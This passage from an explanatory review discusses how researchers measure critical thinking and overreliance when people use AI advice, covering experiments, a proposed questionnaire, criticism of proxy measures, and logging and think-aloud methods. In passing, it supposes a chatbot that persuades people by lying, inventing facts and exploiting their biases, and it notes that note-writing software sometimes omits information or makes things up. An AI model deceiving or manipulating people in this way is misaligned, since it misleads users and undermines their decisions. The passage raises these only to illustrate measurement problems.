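At the end, participants rated four statements about their critical thinking during the task, such as "I evaluated all evidence thoroughly". The critique group's ratings were similar to the other groups' on three of them. On the fourth, "I actively seek evidence that might counter what I already know", the critique group rated themselves about 0.4 standard deviations higher than people who had worked without AI. Tian and colleagues report no such difference between the critique group and the recommendation group, which had relied on the AI more.

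The three groups with AI also rated its help, using statements such as "The AI model helped me think more deeply about my decisions". Their average ratings did not differ significantly. The ratings therefore showed no advantage for the critique, although it looked successful when judged only by overreliance.

The mismatch has several possible explanations. People may have thought more critically without realising it. The critique may have changed their answers by hiding the prediction or making them doubt themselves, without improving their reasoning. The ratings may also be hard to compare, because each person used only one system and had no other to compare it with. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test critical thinking skill, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

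On the questionnaire, the critique group rated the task as more mentally demanding than the recommendation group did (3.9 against 3.3 out of 5), which is plausible because the critique group had to answer more questions. When asked which kind of help they would prefer, 75 of the 102 participants who gave a usable answer chose a direct prediction.

Behaviour and ratings agreed better among the 93 participants who called themselves very familiar with AI. In this subgroup, people who received the critique relied on the AI much less than people who received recommendations (by 1.35 standard deviations) and were more likely to say that it encouraged reflection (by 0.82). But only 66 of the 93 had any help from AI, so each comparison has roughly 20 people per group, and the researchers also divided the sample in several other ways. Those who called themselves very familiar with AI also did worse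 than other participants when they worked alone.

### A proposed questionnaire about engagement

As Lee and colleagues pointed out, a person's final answer does not show whether she thought about the AI's advice before accepting it. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, propose a questionnaire to measure this. They define cognitive engagement as mental work such as evaluating information, comparing options and questioning one's assumptions.

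They collected seven existing questionnaires, mostly from education and health care, and adapted statements to fit decision-support systems:

| Original statement | Adapted statement |
|---|---|
| "I was critical or sceptical of the AI suggestions" | The system helped me to evaluate the recommendation |
| "I take a closer look at my own habits of thinking" | The system helped me to assess my own habits of thinking |
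| "I am in full control of what I do" | I feel in control of the decision |

The proposal, presented at a 2025 workshop, covers only the first stage of developing a questionnaire. The researchers have not yet chosen the final statements or tested whether answers are reliable and valid.

Many of the adapted statements are about the system, while the originals are about the person. Fischer and Schraffenberger made this change because they want to evaluate systems, but it makes the statements harder to answer. A doctor may know that she evaluated a recommendation, but to say whether the system helped her do so, she also has to imagine how she would have decided without it. A doctor who always evaluates recommendations carefully might truthfully disagree that the system helped, and so get a low score for engagement.

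Other statements concern confidence, such as being sure that you understand the consequences of a recommendation. Fischer and Schraffenberger recognise that overconfident people could score well on these without engaging, and suggest balancing them with statements about reflection and alternatives. That would not correct the scores of people who also overrate how much they reflect.

They also hope that the questionnaire could serve as an indirect measure of overreliance. The house-price experiment makes this doubtful, because similar statements about deeper thinking did not distinguish the groups that differed in reliance. They also suggest a more modest use, as a checklist during a decision. A doctor who reads a statement about considering alternatives may then consider one, which could be useful even if her ratings are inaccurate.

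### The objection that studies measure proxies

Sergeeva and Sergeeva (2025), in *THE GOAL*, object more broadly that critical thinking is something people do while they reach a decision, and that its definitions are too vague to say exactly what should be measured. Researchers therefore measure a proxy, something easier to observe that they hope will rise and fall with critical thinking, but Sergeeva and Sergeeva find fault with all the usual proxies.

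Some researchers measure critical thinking by what people end up believing, but people can reach correct beliefs without thinking critically. For example, a chatbot could persuade them of true claims by lying, inventing facts and exploiting their biases. Overreliance scores have the same problem. On true-or-false questions, a person who rejects everything an AI tells her gets an overreliance score of zero without having to think about any of the advice.

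Other studies ask people how they thought, as Lee and colleagues did in their survey of workers. Sergeeva and Sergeeva object that people define critical thinking differently and may misjudge themselves. They cite research in which older people reported as many lapses of memory and attention as younger people, or fewer, but did worse on laboratory memory tests.

The third option is to use standard critical thinking tests. The objections are that multiple-choice answers may not reveal a person's reasoning, that essay graders must use their own judgement, and that researchers still disagree about how well scores predict thinking outside the test.

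Sergeeva and Sergeeva want a measure that does not depend only on the end result or only on self-report, and that captures changes both during and after the decision, but they do not propose one. Their criticism is most damaging to studies that claim to measure critical thinking as a whole. A hospital can directly measure whether its doctors notice when an AI summary leaves out an allergy, without first defining critical thinking.

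They also doubt that people who think critically in an experiment will do so at work. Thinking takes effort, and people tend to stop once they have an acceptable answer. They give the example of doctors, who are quickly adopting software that writes up their notes even though it sometimes leaves out important information or makes things up. Participants in an experiment may be more careful because they know researchers will score their answers.

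### Logs, checks and thinking aloud

Of the measures that are easy to collect, logs of clicks and times come closest to measuring the decision process. They do not depend on memory, and researchers can gather them for thousands of decisions. But they leave out whatever happens away from the screen. According to HIIT, most participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, and one of the researchers, Robin Welsch, concluded that they "blindly trusted the system". Some probably did, but others may have worked through the answer in their heads or on paper and found nothing to ask about, which would have produced the same log.

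Records of checking are easier to interpret, because opening a source or repeating a calculation has an obvious purpose. Many questionnaires also cover checking, so researchers could compare a person's statement that she checks sources with the number she opened. But the right amount of checking depends on what people already know. A nutritionist doesn't need to look up whether pregnant women should eat for two. A participant may also open a page without understanding it. Seeing whether people check more when the advice is doubtful is therefore more informative than counting their checks. Researchers must also give people a way to check the advice. In the food experiment, participants could not search the web as part of the task.

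In a think-aloud study, people say their thoughts aloud as they work, and researchers record and classify what they say. This can reveal doubts that never lead to a click, or that someone accepted an answer because it sounded professional. People do not have to remember their thoughts later, but they are still reporting on themselves, and quick judgements may leave them little to report. Speaking can also change the decision, since someone who hears herself say "I'll just go with that" may think again. Transcribing and classifying take so long that samples are usually small, and researchers still have to decide which remarks count as critical thinking.

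Physical measurements don't require people to describe anything. Fischer and Schraffenberger mention recordings of brain electrical activity and pupil size, both of which require equipment and expertise. These recordings may show that someone is working hard, but not whether their argument is good.

Researchers can use one kind of record to check another. A hospital could insert errors into AI summaries of old patient files, log which parts of the original files doctors open before approving a summary, and record a dozen of the doctors thinking aloud as they work. If doctors who open the relevant page catch more of the errors, and the recordings show that they opened it because something seemed wrong, the hospital can reasonably use the log to measure checking. It could then ask all the doctors how often they check AI summaries and compare their answers with the log.
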